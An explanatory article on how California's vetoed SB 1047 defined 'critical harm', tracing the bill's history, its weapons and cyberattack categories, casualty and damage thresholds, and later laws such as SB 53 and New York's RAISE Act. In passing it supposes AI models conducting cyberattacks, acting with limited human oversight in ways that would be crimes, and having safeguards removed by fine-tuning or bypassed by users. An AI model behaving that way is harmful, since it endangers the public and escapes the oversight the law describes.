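# The definition of "critical harm" in California's SB 1047

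## SB 1047 and what depended on its definition of critical harm

SB 1047, formally the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have imposed safety duties on companies that train the largest AI models. Both houses of the state legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Most of its duties depended on the definition of "critical harm". The term roughly meant mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage that an AI model either caused or substantially helped someone to cause. A developer had to test for the risk of critical harm, take reasonable care to prevent it, and hold back a model if the risk was too high.

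### History and veto

State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis for a hearing on 18 June, names three advocacy groups as the bill's sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. Opponents included the trade associations TechNet, Chamber of Progress and the California Chamber of Commerce. The committee's staff sided with Wiener, arguing that the requirements were "not onerous" because the bill reached only models costing over $100 million in computing power and developers already claimed to carry out similar risk assessments.

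The Senate passed the bill by 32 to 1 on 21 May, and two Assembly committees then approved it by 8 to 0 and 9 to 1, according to LegiScan's legislative tracking page, *CA SB1047* (2024). In mid-August Wiener amended the bill substantially in response to industry advice. Bustamante gives the final votes as 48 to 16 in the Assembly on 28 August and 30 to 9 in the Senate, which had to vote again on the amended text.

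Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to regulate. He wrote that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wanted rules based on evidence about where AI capabilities were heading.

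None of these objections concerns the definition of critical harm, a term that does not appear in the veto message. Newsom twice used the phrase "catastrophic harm" without disputing the bill's account of such harm, and he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. His complaint about size concerned the definition of "covered model". The two definitions are linked, because a harm was critical only if a covered model, or a copy of one, had caused or materially enabled it. A disaster that someone caused using only a small specialised model therefore fell outside the definition of critical harm, however many people it killed. Newsom's argument is relevant to that exclusion, though he did not connect it to the definition.

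A later California bill, SB 53 of 2025, uses the term "catastrophic risk" instead of "critical harm". New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 of 2026 also regulate the developers of the most advanced models and contain related definitions.

### Covered models, derivatives and developers

The enrolled text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), dated 3 September 2024, is the version that both houses passed. Three other definitions in the bill determine whose models and whose conduct "critical harm" could cover.

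A **covered model** was, at first, an AI model whose training both took more than 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps) and used more than $100 million of computing power at average cloud prices. A model made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further so that its internal numerical parameters change) also counted if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency would have reset the computing thresholds every year, but the dollar amounts could rise only with inflation. In June 2024, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection estimated that the most advanced models of the day had used about a tenth of the computing power needed to qualify, so the bill was aimed at models that did not yet exist.

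A **covered model derivative** was a copy of a covered model: an unmodified copy, a copy with changes other than fine-tuning, a copy with fine-tuning below the threshold, or a copy combined with other software. The clause on fine-tuned copies covered only those whose fine-tuning stayed within 3 × 10^25 operations but cost *more* than $10 million. Read literally, this meant that a copy fine-tuned for $50,000 to remove its safeguards was not a derivative unless the person who fine-tuned it also combined it with other software. This looks like a drafting error, because the June wording had no cost condition in that clause, and the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, which the bill's supporters circulated, describes a derivative simply as a copy or modified version of a covered model.

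A **developer** was the person or company that did the initial training of a covered model, or that fine-tuned one past both the computing and the cost thresholds. Anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning had no obligations as a developer. Nathan Calvin, then senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, presents this as a protection for open-source work in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The original developer's duties to be able to shut models down and to report incidents covered only the derivatives it controlled, but its duty to take reasonable care over safeguards also covered derivatives controlled by others. That mattered most for open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify.

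### The structure of the definition

SB 1047 defines "critical harm" in proposed section 22602(g) of the Business and Professions Code. The harm must be "caused or materially enabled by" a covered model or covered model derivative, and it must fall into one of four categories.

- (A) Someone creates or uses a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, with mass casualties as the result.
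- (B) Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure lead to mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, where a model conducts the attacks or gives precise instructions for them.
- (C) A model acting with limited human oversight brings about mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, through conduct that would be a crime of certain kinds if a human did it.
- (D) Other grave harms to public safety and security occur that are comparable in severity to the first three.

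The definition's second paragraph excludes three kinds of harm. The first is harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find without a covered model. The second is harm from a covered model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the software's ability to do that harm. The last is harm that the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model did not cause or materially enable. The definition's third paragraph adjusts the dollar amounts for inflation each year from 2026.

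To apply the definition to an event, a court would have had to find that the event fitted one of the four categories, that a covered model or derivative had caused or materially enabled it, and that no exclusion applied. The court would have considered causation twice, for the model under the opening words and for the developer's own acts under the last exclusion. The $500 million figure appears only in (B) and (C). Category (A) requires mass casualties, and (D) sets its threshold by comparison with the other three. The section does not define two key phrases, "mass casualties" and "materially enabled".

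### From "hazardous capability" to "critical harm"

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve published versions of the bill by date. For the first four months, "critical harm" was a minor term. The main concept in the bill as introduced, the State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), was "hazardous capability", a covered model's capability to be used to enable any of four listed harms. The bill defined "critical harm" only by reference to that list.

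Those early versions were built around an exemption. Before training a model, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination". The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* explains that this meant the developer could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. A model that met this standard was exempt from most of the bill's other duties. The 5 June version, the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024), renamed the exemption a "limited duty exemption" and changed the standard to "reasonable assurance", but kept the same design. The California Chamber of Commerce called the requirement a catch-22 because a developer had to make the decision before training the model but could not know what the model was capable of without training it.

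The Assembly's privacy committee accepted much of this criticism in June and removed the exemption, so every developer of a covered model would have to assess the model's risks. The committee's staff also disliked having two interdependent terms for the same dangers, and they rewrote the bill to refer to the risk of "causing or enabling a critical harm".

The revision shifted the emphasis from what a model could do to what harm was likely to result. For example, a model might contain enough information to help with a biological weapon but have safeguards that reliably stopped users from accessing it. Under the February text, that model had a hazardous capability and so could not qualify for the exemption. Under the enrolled text, the developer's tests had to take safeguards into account "as appropriate", and the developer could release the model if the remaining risk was not unreasonable.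 The developer still had to assess before release whether the model was "reasonably capable" of causing or materially enabling critical harm, but finding that it was did not by itself rule out release.

| Date in 2024 | Version | Status of the term |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Introduced | "Hazardous capability" is the main term; "critical harm" only refers to its list |
| 20 March to 5 June | Six amended versions | "Hazardous capability" remains the main term |
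| 20 June | Amended after the Assembly privacy committee's vote | "Critical harm" becomes the main term, with four categories and an exclusion for publicly accessible information |
| 3 July | Amended after the Assembly Judiciary Committee's vote | "Critical harm" remains the main term |
| 19 and 22 August | Wiener's August amendments | Changes to causation and to the exclusion for public information; duties of "reasonable care" replace "reasonable assurance" |
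| 3 September | Enrolled | Same definition as on 22 August |

The last row is based on the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024), which shows the final two versions of the bill side by side. The definition of "critical harm" is identical in both.

### Where the term did its work

Nearly every duty that the enrolled text of SB 1047 placed on developers referred to "critical harm". Before training a model, a developer had to adopt a written safety and security protocol that would fulfil its duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model or derivative that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling critical harm. Before release, it had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of such harm, and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk remained, it could not release the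 model or use it, except for training, evaluation or compliance with the law. It had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's Attorney General, defined as an event that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, such as a theft of the model's weights. The bill also protected employees who went to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner with reasonable cause to believe that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if their employer had broken no law.

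The bill's whistleblower clause relies on the definition of critical harm but does not fit it well. The clause protects reports about any AI model, "including a model that is not a covered model". But the bill defines a critical harm as one that a covered model or derivative causes or materially enables, so read literally, a model outside those classes could not pose a risk of critical harm on its own. A court would probably have read the clause as referring to the four kinds of harm, regardless of which model was involved, because otherwise the quoted words would have almost no effect.

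The term would also have helped determine which models the bill covered in the future. When the Government Operations Agency reset the computing thresholds, it would have had to ensure that "covered model" applied to models posing a significant risk of causing or materially enabling critical harms. Newsom criticized the definition of "covered model" but not the definition of "critical harm" that was meant to guide its revision over time.

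### The duty and the penalty

Accounts of the bill often conflated the harm a developer had to guard against with the harm that exposed it to a fine. The New York Times reported in *California A.I. Bill Is Amended; Vote Is Expected by End of August* that the Attorney General would be able to sue companies if their technologies "caused serious harm". A reader could easily conclude, contrary to the bill's text, that nothing happened to a developer until a catastrophe had occurred.

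Section 22606(a) let the Attorney General sue over any violation of the bill. Paragraph (1) allowed civil penalties against a developer that broke its safety duties only if the violation caused death or bodily harm to another person, harm to property, or the theft or misappropriation of property, or if it amounted to "an imminent risk or threat to public safety". The paragraph set no minimum number of victims or dollar amount of harm, and it did not use the words "critical harm". For a first violation, the maximum penalty was 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and for a later one it was 30 percent. Calvin describes the requirement of actual harm or imminent risk as an August concession to stakeholders who feared premature enforcement. The requirement did not apply to injunctions, which a court could grant before anyone was hurt, although Calvin notes that California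 law already sets a high bar for them.

The thresholds of mass casualties and $500 million in damage therefore determined which harms developers had to plan for, but not the smallest injury for which the state could fine them.

In a hypothetical case, a company spends $150 million on computing power to train a covered model. The company writes in its safety protocol that a filter will block requests for help with attacks on water systems, because a large attack of that kind could be a critical harm. Under pressure to launch, managers release the model with the filter switched off. A user then gets step-by-step instructions from the model and breaks into the controls of a small-town water plant, where a chlorine leak injures one worker.

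One injured worker is not mass casualties, and the damage is far below $500 million, so no critical harm has occurred. But the company failed in its duty to implement its protocol as written. If the Attorney General could show that the filter would have stopped the attack, the violation would count as causing bodily harm, and the company would face a penalty of up to $15 million, plus damages.

The outcome would have been different on other facts. If the filter had been off but no attack had followed, the state could have sought an injunction, but it could have sought a penalty only if the missing filter amounted to an imminent threat to public safety. If the company had followed its protocol and taken reasonable care in every other respect, and the user had bypassed the filter in a way nobody could reasonably have foreseen, there would have been no violation and no penalty, even if the leak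 had killed thousands. If the same model had given a patient the wrong dose of a medicine and the patient had died, the bill would most likely not have applied. Its duties of care concerned the risk of critical harm, and guarding poorly against a single overdose would not by itself have breached them. The patient's family would have had to rely on ordinary negligence law, which the bill left in place.

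## Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that cause mass casualties

Category (A) covered the "creation or use" of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but only "in a manner that results in mass casualties". A radiological weapon, such as a "dirty bomb", spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Legislators rewrote much of the bill around this clause but did not change its wording. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the March 2024 version lists it in the same words, then as a hazardous capability, and the California Legislature passed it in August. Neither version defines the weapons or gives a number of casualties.

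### Creation and use

The words "creation or use" covered a model's contribution at either stage. Someone might get a model's help to make a nerve agent and then release it unaided, or steal a finished weapon and ask a model how to spread its contents. Either case could be a critical harm if enough people died or fell ill. Creation alone could also cause mass casualties, for example if a would-be attacker lost control of a pathogen while growing it.

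A court would almost certainly have applied the phrase "in a manner that results in mass casualties" to the "creation" of a weapon as well as its "use". The phrase could be read as applying only to "use", in which case making a nerve agent would have been a critical harm even if nobody ever released it. But the phrase follows both words, and the clause belongs to a list of "harms". Category (D) also covers other harms of "comparable severity" to this one, which would make little sense if a weapon that was never released qualified.

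On this reading, category (A) was narrower than the criminal law on the same weapons. California's Penal Code, as printed in Justia's *2011 California Code* (2011), sets a prison term of 4, 8 or 12 years for making or possessing a weapon of mass destruction without lawful authority, even if no one is harmed. Federal law similarly bans developing, producing or possessing a biological agent for use as a weapon. The Congressional Research Service notes that federal law also punishes attempts, threats and conspiracies.

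The difference had limited practical effect, because SB 1047's main duties concerned the risk of critical harm. Suppose police find a litre of sarin, a nerve agent, that someone made with detailed help from a covered model. The sarin has hurt nobody, so no critical harm has occurred. But the developer had to assess before release whether the model was reasonably capable of materially enabling such a harm, and the discovery would be strong evidence that it was. It might also count as a reportable safety incident if it showed that the model's safeguards had critically failed and that the risk of critical harm had demonstrably risen.

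### What counted as a weapon

The bill contained no definition, so a court would probably have looked at existing statutes. The bill's findings supported doing so because they list biological, chemical and nuclear weapons as examples of "weapons of mass destruction", a term that both California and federal law define.

California's Penal Code, as published by FindLaw, lists chemical warfare agents, weaponized and restricted biological agents, and nuclear and radiological agents. It also lists the intentional release of industrial agents as a weapon, and aircraft, vessels and vehicles used as destructive weapons. In a fuller extract on Counsel Stack, a legal research site, the section names specific chemicals, including sarin, VX and phosgene, and also covers their analogs.

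The federal definition, in FindLaw's *18 U.S.C. § 2332a*, depends more on a weapon's purpose. It covers any weapon "designed or intended" to kill or seriously injure people with poisonous chemicals, any weapon involving a biological agent or toxin, and any weapon designed to release dangerous levels of radiation. It also covers "destructive devices", which include ordinary bombs and grenades.

Neither definition would have bound a court applying SB 1047, because each is limited to its own part of the law. But both cover the central cases, such as nerve gas and dirty bombs. They also cover weapons that category (A) left out. A truck bomb, for example, is a weapon of mass destruction in the federal sense, but a conventional bomb is not a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. If someone had used a model to plan a truck bombing, the attack would have had to qualify under another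 category, however many people it killed.

Industrial chemicals are a harder case. If an attacker had opened the valves of a chlorine tank beside a stadium, a court would probably have treated the chlorine as a chemical weapon, even though nobody had built a weapon in the usual sense. The Penal Code covers an intentional release of this kind, and the legislature's findings for the same article, which Justia reproduces, refer expressly to industrial and commercial chemicals. The federal test of intent also supports this reading.

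Category (A) most likely would not have covered an accident in legitimate research. If a well-meaning scientist engineered a dangerous virus with a model's help and the virus escaped, thousands of people might die without anyone having created or used a "weapon".

### How many casualties were "mass casualties"

Existing weapons laws would have been less useful for deciding how many victims amount to "mass casualties". Neither the federal nor the California definition of a weapon of mass destruction sets a minimum. California's Penal Code punishes the use of such weapons according to their effects, but Eisner Gorin's *Penal Code 11418 PC*, a law firm's summary, describes the relevant effect as "widespread" illness or death, which is no more precise than "mass casualties".

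Other official usage varies. Casualties normally include the injured as well as the dead. Emergency planners tend to define a mass casualty incident as one that produces more patients than local services can manage with their ordinary procedures. By that test, a bus crash with 15 badly hurt passengers might qualify in a rural county but not in Los Angeles. A 2013 federal law on help for local police investigations uses a low threshold, defining "mass killings" as three or more killings in a single incident.

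A court would probably have set the threshold for mass casualties well above three. Categories (B) and (C) treat mass casualties as an alternative to $500 million of damage, which suggests that the legislature saw the two as similarly grave. When US regulators weigh the costs of safety rules, they value one prevented death at roughly $13 million, and at that rate $500 million equals about 38 deaths. The drafters may not have made this calculation, but it suggests a threshold in the dozens.

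The vagueness of "mass casualties" would seldom have decided a case, because a developer's civil penalty did not depend on whether a critical harm had occurred and safety tests cannot predict casualties with much precision. Tests can measure whether a model helps someone culture a bacterium, but not whether the resulting attack would kill 20 people or 200. The exact threshold would have mattered mainly for weapons that could kill only a few people, such as a small amount of poison that could kill a household.

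### Weapons that damage only property

Property damage alone did not satisfy category (A). For example, a weapon that contaminated a city centre but hurt nobody would have fallen outside the category, however much the cleanup cost.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, supported the bill but asked Wiener to count property damage caused by weapons as well as mass casualties. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis quotes the Institute's argument that the provisions on cyberattacks and autonomous crime counted property damage, while those on weapons required mass casualties.

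In the March version of the bill, the provisions on cyberattacks and autonomous crime applied only if damage reached $500 million. By the enrolled text, legislators had expanded both to cover mass casualties as well. The weapons provision, category (A), still has no dollar figure.

The omission is hard to defend. A dirty bomb may kill few people and do most of its harm through contamination and evacuation. An attacker who spread foot-and-mouth disease through California's cattle could cause enormous losses without making anyone ill. According to Eisner Gorin, the Penal Code already separately punishes the use of these weapons to damage crops, livestock, food and water supplies, or natural resources.

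Category (D), for other grave harms of comparable severity, would probably have covered the worst cases. A developer could have argued that category (D) should not restore property damage to the weapons category, because the legislature had counted such damage in two other categories and left it out of that one, even after a supporter asked for it. That argument has some force, but a court would have had good reason to reject it, because it would make a radiological attack that caused $2 billion in damage less serious under the bill than a cyberattack on a power grid that caused $500 million.

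### Two past attacks

The 1995 Tokyo sarin attack and the 2001 US anthrax letters illustrate how the clause might have worked. Neither involved AI, so the illustration assumes that in each case the attackers had used a covered model and that it had materially enabled the weapon.

On 20 March 1995, members of the religious group Aum Shinrikyo released sarin on five Tokyo subway trains during the morning rush hour. Thirteen people died, and a fourteenth victim died in 2020. About 50 others had severe injuries, close to 1,000 had temporary vision problems, and more than 5,000 sought medical treatment. The attack fits category (A) on almost any reading, regardless of its economic cost. California's Penal Code names sarin as a chemical warfare agent, and the attack sent thousands of patients to the city's hospitals in a single day. A court would have excluded it only by counting deaths alone and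 requiring several dozen.

The 2001 anthrax attacks are a much weaker case. In September and October, letters containing anthrax spores reached news organisations and the offices of two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. Decontamination alone cost an estimated $320 million, and the FBI put the total damage at more than $1 billion. The spores were plainly a biological weapon, but a court might well have decided that 22 victims, over several weeks and in several states, were not mass casualties. The damage would not have counted under category (A), although the FBI's estimate was more than twice the bill's threshold for cyberattacks.

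The state would probably have had to rely on category (D) to treat the anthrax letters as a critical harm. It could have argued that the attack was as grave as the harms in the other categories because it killed five people, closed congressional offices and postal centres, and cost around $1 billion.

Before release, the developer had to consider what the model was reasonably capable of enabling, so the low death toll would have been a poor excuse for neglecting its duties. The same spores might have killed far more people in the ventilation system of a crowded building.

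### How later laws replaced the term with numbers

California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that use numbers in place of "mass casualties". Under SB 53, reproduced unofficially in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk must, among other conditions, involve a single incident that threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. A model can contribute to such a risk by, for example, "providing expert-level assistance" to someone who makes or releases a weapon of a kind listed in category (A).

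The version of New York's RAISE Act that passed in 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), kept SB 1047's term "critical harm" and its phrases "creation or use" and "materially enabled". It set the threshold at 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damages. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed that text and adopted California's lower threshold of more than 50 people. The amending bill became law on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*.

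Illinois uses the same test in SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. A separate Illinois bill had used "critical harm" and the figure of 100. As of early December 2026, only California's law is in force. The Illinois law and the amended New York law both take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

| Text | Threshold for people | Threshold for property damage by a weapon | What the model must do |
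|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, enrolled 2024 | "Mass casualties" | None | Cause or materially enable the harm |
| RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion | Cause or materially enable the harm |
| SB 53, amended RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Provide expert-level assistance in creating or releasing the weapon |

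Some of the old uncertainty remains even with numerical thresholds, because none of these laws defines "serious injury". The Tokyo attack killed or severely injured a little over 60 people, enough to meet the 50-person threshold but not New York's original threshold of 100. If temporary loss of vision counted as a serious injury, the attack would exceed both thresholds many times over.

Even official summaries can omit serious injuries from the threshold. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) introduces it as "more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage", although its detailed account of the bill includes serious injuries.

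The later laws close the gap that the Future of Life Institute identified, because their property threshold applies to weapons as well as to other harms. The anthrax letters would still be a borderline case. Their 22 victims are below every casualty threshold in the table, so the letters would qualify only if they caused more than $1 billion in property damage or loss in a single incident, and the sender posted them in batches about three weeks apart.

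SB 53's phrase "expert-level assistance" also narrows what help counts. Under SB 1047, fairly basic help could have been enough if it made a substantial difference to the attacker. For example, a trained chemist might know how to make a nerve agent but need a model to write convincing letters to suppliers. The letters might be essential to the plot, but writing them takes no expertise in weapons. SB 53 does not define "expert-level", and a court could reasonably decide that this help did not qualify.

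### Developers' own thresholds

SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they set and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Several companies already had such thresholds for weapons. In 2025 they began adding safeguards because they could not rule out that a new model had reached those thresholds.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a stricter set of protections called AI Safety Level 3. The threshold for these protections was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to create or obtain and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model had this ability, but said it could not rule it out the way it had for earlier models.

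OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a product that can carry out tasks on a computer. It treated the underlying model as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, a level at which, by OpenAI's description, a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this and was acting as a precaution. In August, Google added safeguards to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after the model reached an early-warning level for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

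Later, during the debate in Illinois, WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* reported testimony that three leading companies' own evaluations had found that their models could provide meaningful assistance in building a biological weapon. This claim is stronger than those Anthropic and OpenAI made in mid-2025, though evaluations of newer models may explain part of the difference.

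The thresholds that Anthropic and OpenAI used depend on who gets help and how much, and neither includes a number of victims. In this respect they are closer to "hazardous capability" in SB 1047's early versions than to "critical harm" in the enrolled text. If Claude Opus 4 had been a covered model, Anthropic's statement that it could not rule out dangerous assistance would have made the February 2024 version's exemption very hard to claim. The same statement would not have blocked the model's release by itself under the enrolled text.

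## Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and the $500 million threshold

Category (B) covered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, if a model carried out the attack or gave "precise instructions" for it. Short accounts of the bill tend to omit some of these conditions. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill*, for example, mentions only attacks that cause over $500 million in damages, but an attack that killed hundreds of people by disabling a hospital network would have qualified even if it caused less damage than that. The California Legislature defined "critical infrastructure" in the enrolled text but did not define "cyberattack", "precise instructions" or "damage".

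### What counted as critical infrastructure

SB 1047 defined critical infrastructure as assets, systems and networks, physical or virtual, if disabling them would have a "debilitating effect" on public health, safety, or physical or economic security "in the state". This resembles the federal definition, which covers systems so vital to the United States that losing them would debilitate national security, the economy or public health. Federal agencies work from a list of 16 sectors, including energy, water, health care, financial services and critical manufacturing. SB 1047 had no such list, so a court would have had to consider what would happen if the particular system failed.

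The words "in the state" describe where people would suffer the effect, so the system itself could be anywhere. A transmission line in Oregon that supplies California with power could qualify, and so could a data centre in Virginia that California's hospitals depend on. A pipeline that serves only the East Coast would not qualify, even if an attack on it caused severe shortages there. The $500 million of damage had no such geographic limit, so losses in other states and countries could apparently have counted towards the total once an attack had hit a system that California depended on.

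The definition is less clear about how large the effect in California had to be. The failure of a small town's water plant would harm safety in one part of the state without debilitating the whole state. A court would probably have accepted a serious local effect, because the definition does not require a statewide one and the thresholds for casualties and damage already excluded small incidents.

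The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* (2024) describes critical infrastructure more broadly, as "basically anything economically important or that matters a lot for health and safety". This is about right for health and safety but too broad for the economy. A large employer can be important to its region even if its closure would not have a debilitating effect on economic security.

The bill defined critical infrastructure by what would happen if a system failed, so an attack did not have to disable the system to qualify. An intruder who stole data from a power company without interrupting the supply would still have attacked critical infrastructure, but such a theft would seldom have caused enough damage to be a critical harm.

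The bill also required a developer shutting down a model to take into account, as appropriate, the risk that the shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure, for instance because a utility relied on the model.

### How the wording changed

Legislators revised category (B) more than they revised the weapons clause. The main changes concerned what the model had to do.

| Version | Threshold | The model's part | Attacks that counted together |
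|---|---|---|---|
| 20 March 2024 | $500 million of damage | Have a capability that someone could use to enable the harm | "Cyberattacks" |
| 20 June | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage | Cause or enable the harm | A single incident or "multiple related incidents" |
| 3 July | Same | Provide precise instructions | One cyberattack or a series |
| 22 August and enrolled text | Same | Conduct the attack or provide precise instructions | One cyberattack or a series |

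The first row follows the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, which describes the harm as at least $500 million of "damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure". The second follows *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill with the amendments the committee proposed in June. Neither version limited what kind of help from a model counted as enabling the harm. A model that wrote the emails that tricked a utility's employees into revealing their passwords could have enabled the attack that followed.

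The July amendments added the requirement of precise instructions. *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*, an article from ASIS, an association of security professionals, mentions this requirement. The article came out after the final votes in August, but it evidently relies on the 3 July text, because it still describes the Frontier Model Division, a proposed regulator that Wiener's August amendments removed.

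Read literally, the new wording covered a model that told a person how to attack a power grid but not a model that attacked the grid itself. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, which reflects the bill as of mid-August, has the same gap. An amendment made by 22 August closed it by adding the words "conducting, or". Calvin's overview of the August amendments does not mention this change, perhaps because it looked like a correction. Without it, the state would have had to rely on category (C) for an attack by a model, and that category applied only if the model acted with limited human oversight and its conduct would have been a crime.

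### What "precise instructions" took in

The word "precise" must have excluded some of the help a model might give, since otherwise "instructions" would have been enough. It is hard to decide how much it excluded.

The clause would almost certainly not have covered a general explanation from a model, such as how ransomware encrypts a company's files or why the controllers in old power stations accept commands without checking who sent them. Such an explanation is useful background for an attacker, but it does not give instructions for an attack. The exclusion for publicly accessible information would usually have applied as well.

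Finding a flaw in software is harder to classify. Suppose a model examines the program that runs a water plant's pumps and reports that a certain message makes it crash. The report identifies the weakness precisely, but an attacker may still have to work out how to reach the plant's network, send the message and stop the operators from recovering. A developer could fairly argue that describing a flaw is different from giving instructions for an attack. That argument weakens as the report becomes more detailed. If the report explained how to trigger the flaw on that plant's equipment, a court might well have called it precise instructions.

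Working attack code would probably have qualified as instructions if it suited the target. Code is literally a set of instructions, though a computer follows them rather than a person. It would also have been strange for the clause to cover a written list of steps but not a finished program that performs them. Section 7 of the bill required courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes, which supports including code. The case for including generic code is weaker. Ransomware attacks use routines that encrypt files, for example, but such routines also have ordinary uses and contain no directions for carrying out an attack.

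The clearest case is a model that runs the attack, which the word "conducting" covers. Category (B) does not require the model to act without supervision, so a person could have chosen the target and approved every step.

Some kinds of help could be essential to an attack but fall outside the clause. A model might write a convincing phishing email, translate a ransom demand or help a gang launder its payment. Any of these could have been enough under the June text if the help had enabled the damage. Under the enrolled text, the state would have had to argue that the help amounted to instructions for the attack, or rely on category (D), which covered other harms of comparable severity.

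A commenter on Mowshowitz's guide feared that the clause was too broad. He argued that a competent coding model could exploit insecure software and cause more than $500 million in damage, so the bill might make it illegal to release any such model that users could trick into ignoring its safeguards. He suggested exempting cyberattack help that a human expert could also have given, and leaving companies to fix their own software.

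He was right that these skills are useful, since a model that finds flaws for an attacker can also find them for the company that needs to repair them. But the bill prohibited release only if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable, and Mowshowitz notes that the legal standard of reasonableness weighs costs against benefits. A developer could have pointed to the model's value to defenders, and could have reduced the risk by restricting its most dangerous functions to vetted security firms. The developer of an open-weight model could not have enforced such a restriction, because anyone can modify the model.

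### What counted as $500 million of damage

Cyberattacks seldom destroy much physical property. Most of the cost of a large attack comes from investigating it, rebuilding computer systems and losing business in the meantime, so whether an attack reached the threshold could have depended on whether "damage" included these costs.

The wording of category (C) suggests that "damage" has a broad meaning. Category (C) uses "property damage, or property loss" to describe a model's conduct, but "damage" alone for the $500 million threshold. Category (B) also uses "damage" alone. On a broad reading, the total could have included recovery costs, ransom payments, revenue lost while systems were down, and losses that spread to customers and suppliers.

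A developer might have argued that SB 1047 left out victims' costs, including revenue lost because of an interruption in service, because it mentioned only "damage". The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, defines "damage" as impairment of data or computer systems and calls victims' costs "loss". The argument is not very convincing, because an impaired computer system has no obvious dollar value apart from the costs that follow from it.

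It is more doubtful that a fall in the victim's share price would count toward the $500 million, and the bill did not settle the question. Investors sell partly because they expect the company to face repair bills and lost revenue, so adding the fall in share value to those costs would count some of the same loss twice.

A court would also have had to decide which attacks to add together. Suppose a gang gets one set of instructions from a covered model and uses it against 60 California hospitals over three months, at a cost of $20 million each. The attacks share a perpetrator, a method and a purpose, so they form a "series of cyberattacks", and the total of $1.2 billion is well over the threshold. If 60 unconnected criminals each attacked one hospital with help from the same model, the total would be the same, but it would be hard to call their attacks a series.

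The state could still have pointed out that the clause begins with damage from "cyberattacks", in the plural, and that the model was a common cause. The June wording would have weakened that argument, because it expressly required the incidents to be related, though the ordinary meaning of "series" also implies some connection. Whether the attacks must be connected matters because a widely available model might do most of its harm through many small attacks by people who have never met.

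The annual inflation adjustment would have followed California's consumer price index. At 3 percent inflation, the threshold would have been $515 million after the first adjustment and about $672 million after ten.

### Five past attacks

The costs of real attacks help show how high the $500 million threshold was. None of the five attacks below is known to have involved a covered model, so the comparison assumes that a model conducted each one or gave precise instructions for it.

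| Attack | Published cost | At least $500 million? | Critical infrastructure under the bill? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | More than $10 billion worldwide | Yes, in total | Some of the victims |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Ransom of about $4.4 million, plus wider losses with no agreed total | Not on the ransom alone | Probably not, because it served other states |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | About $3.1 billion | Yes | Very likely |
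| CDK Global, 2024 | About $1 billion | Yes | Probably not |
| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | About £1.9 billion ($2.5 billion) | Yes, if wider losses count | Probably not |

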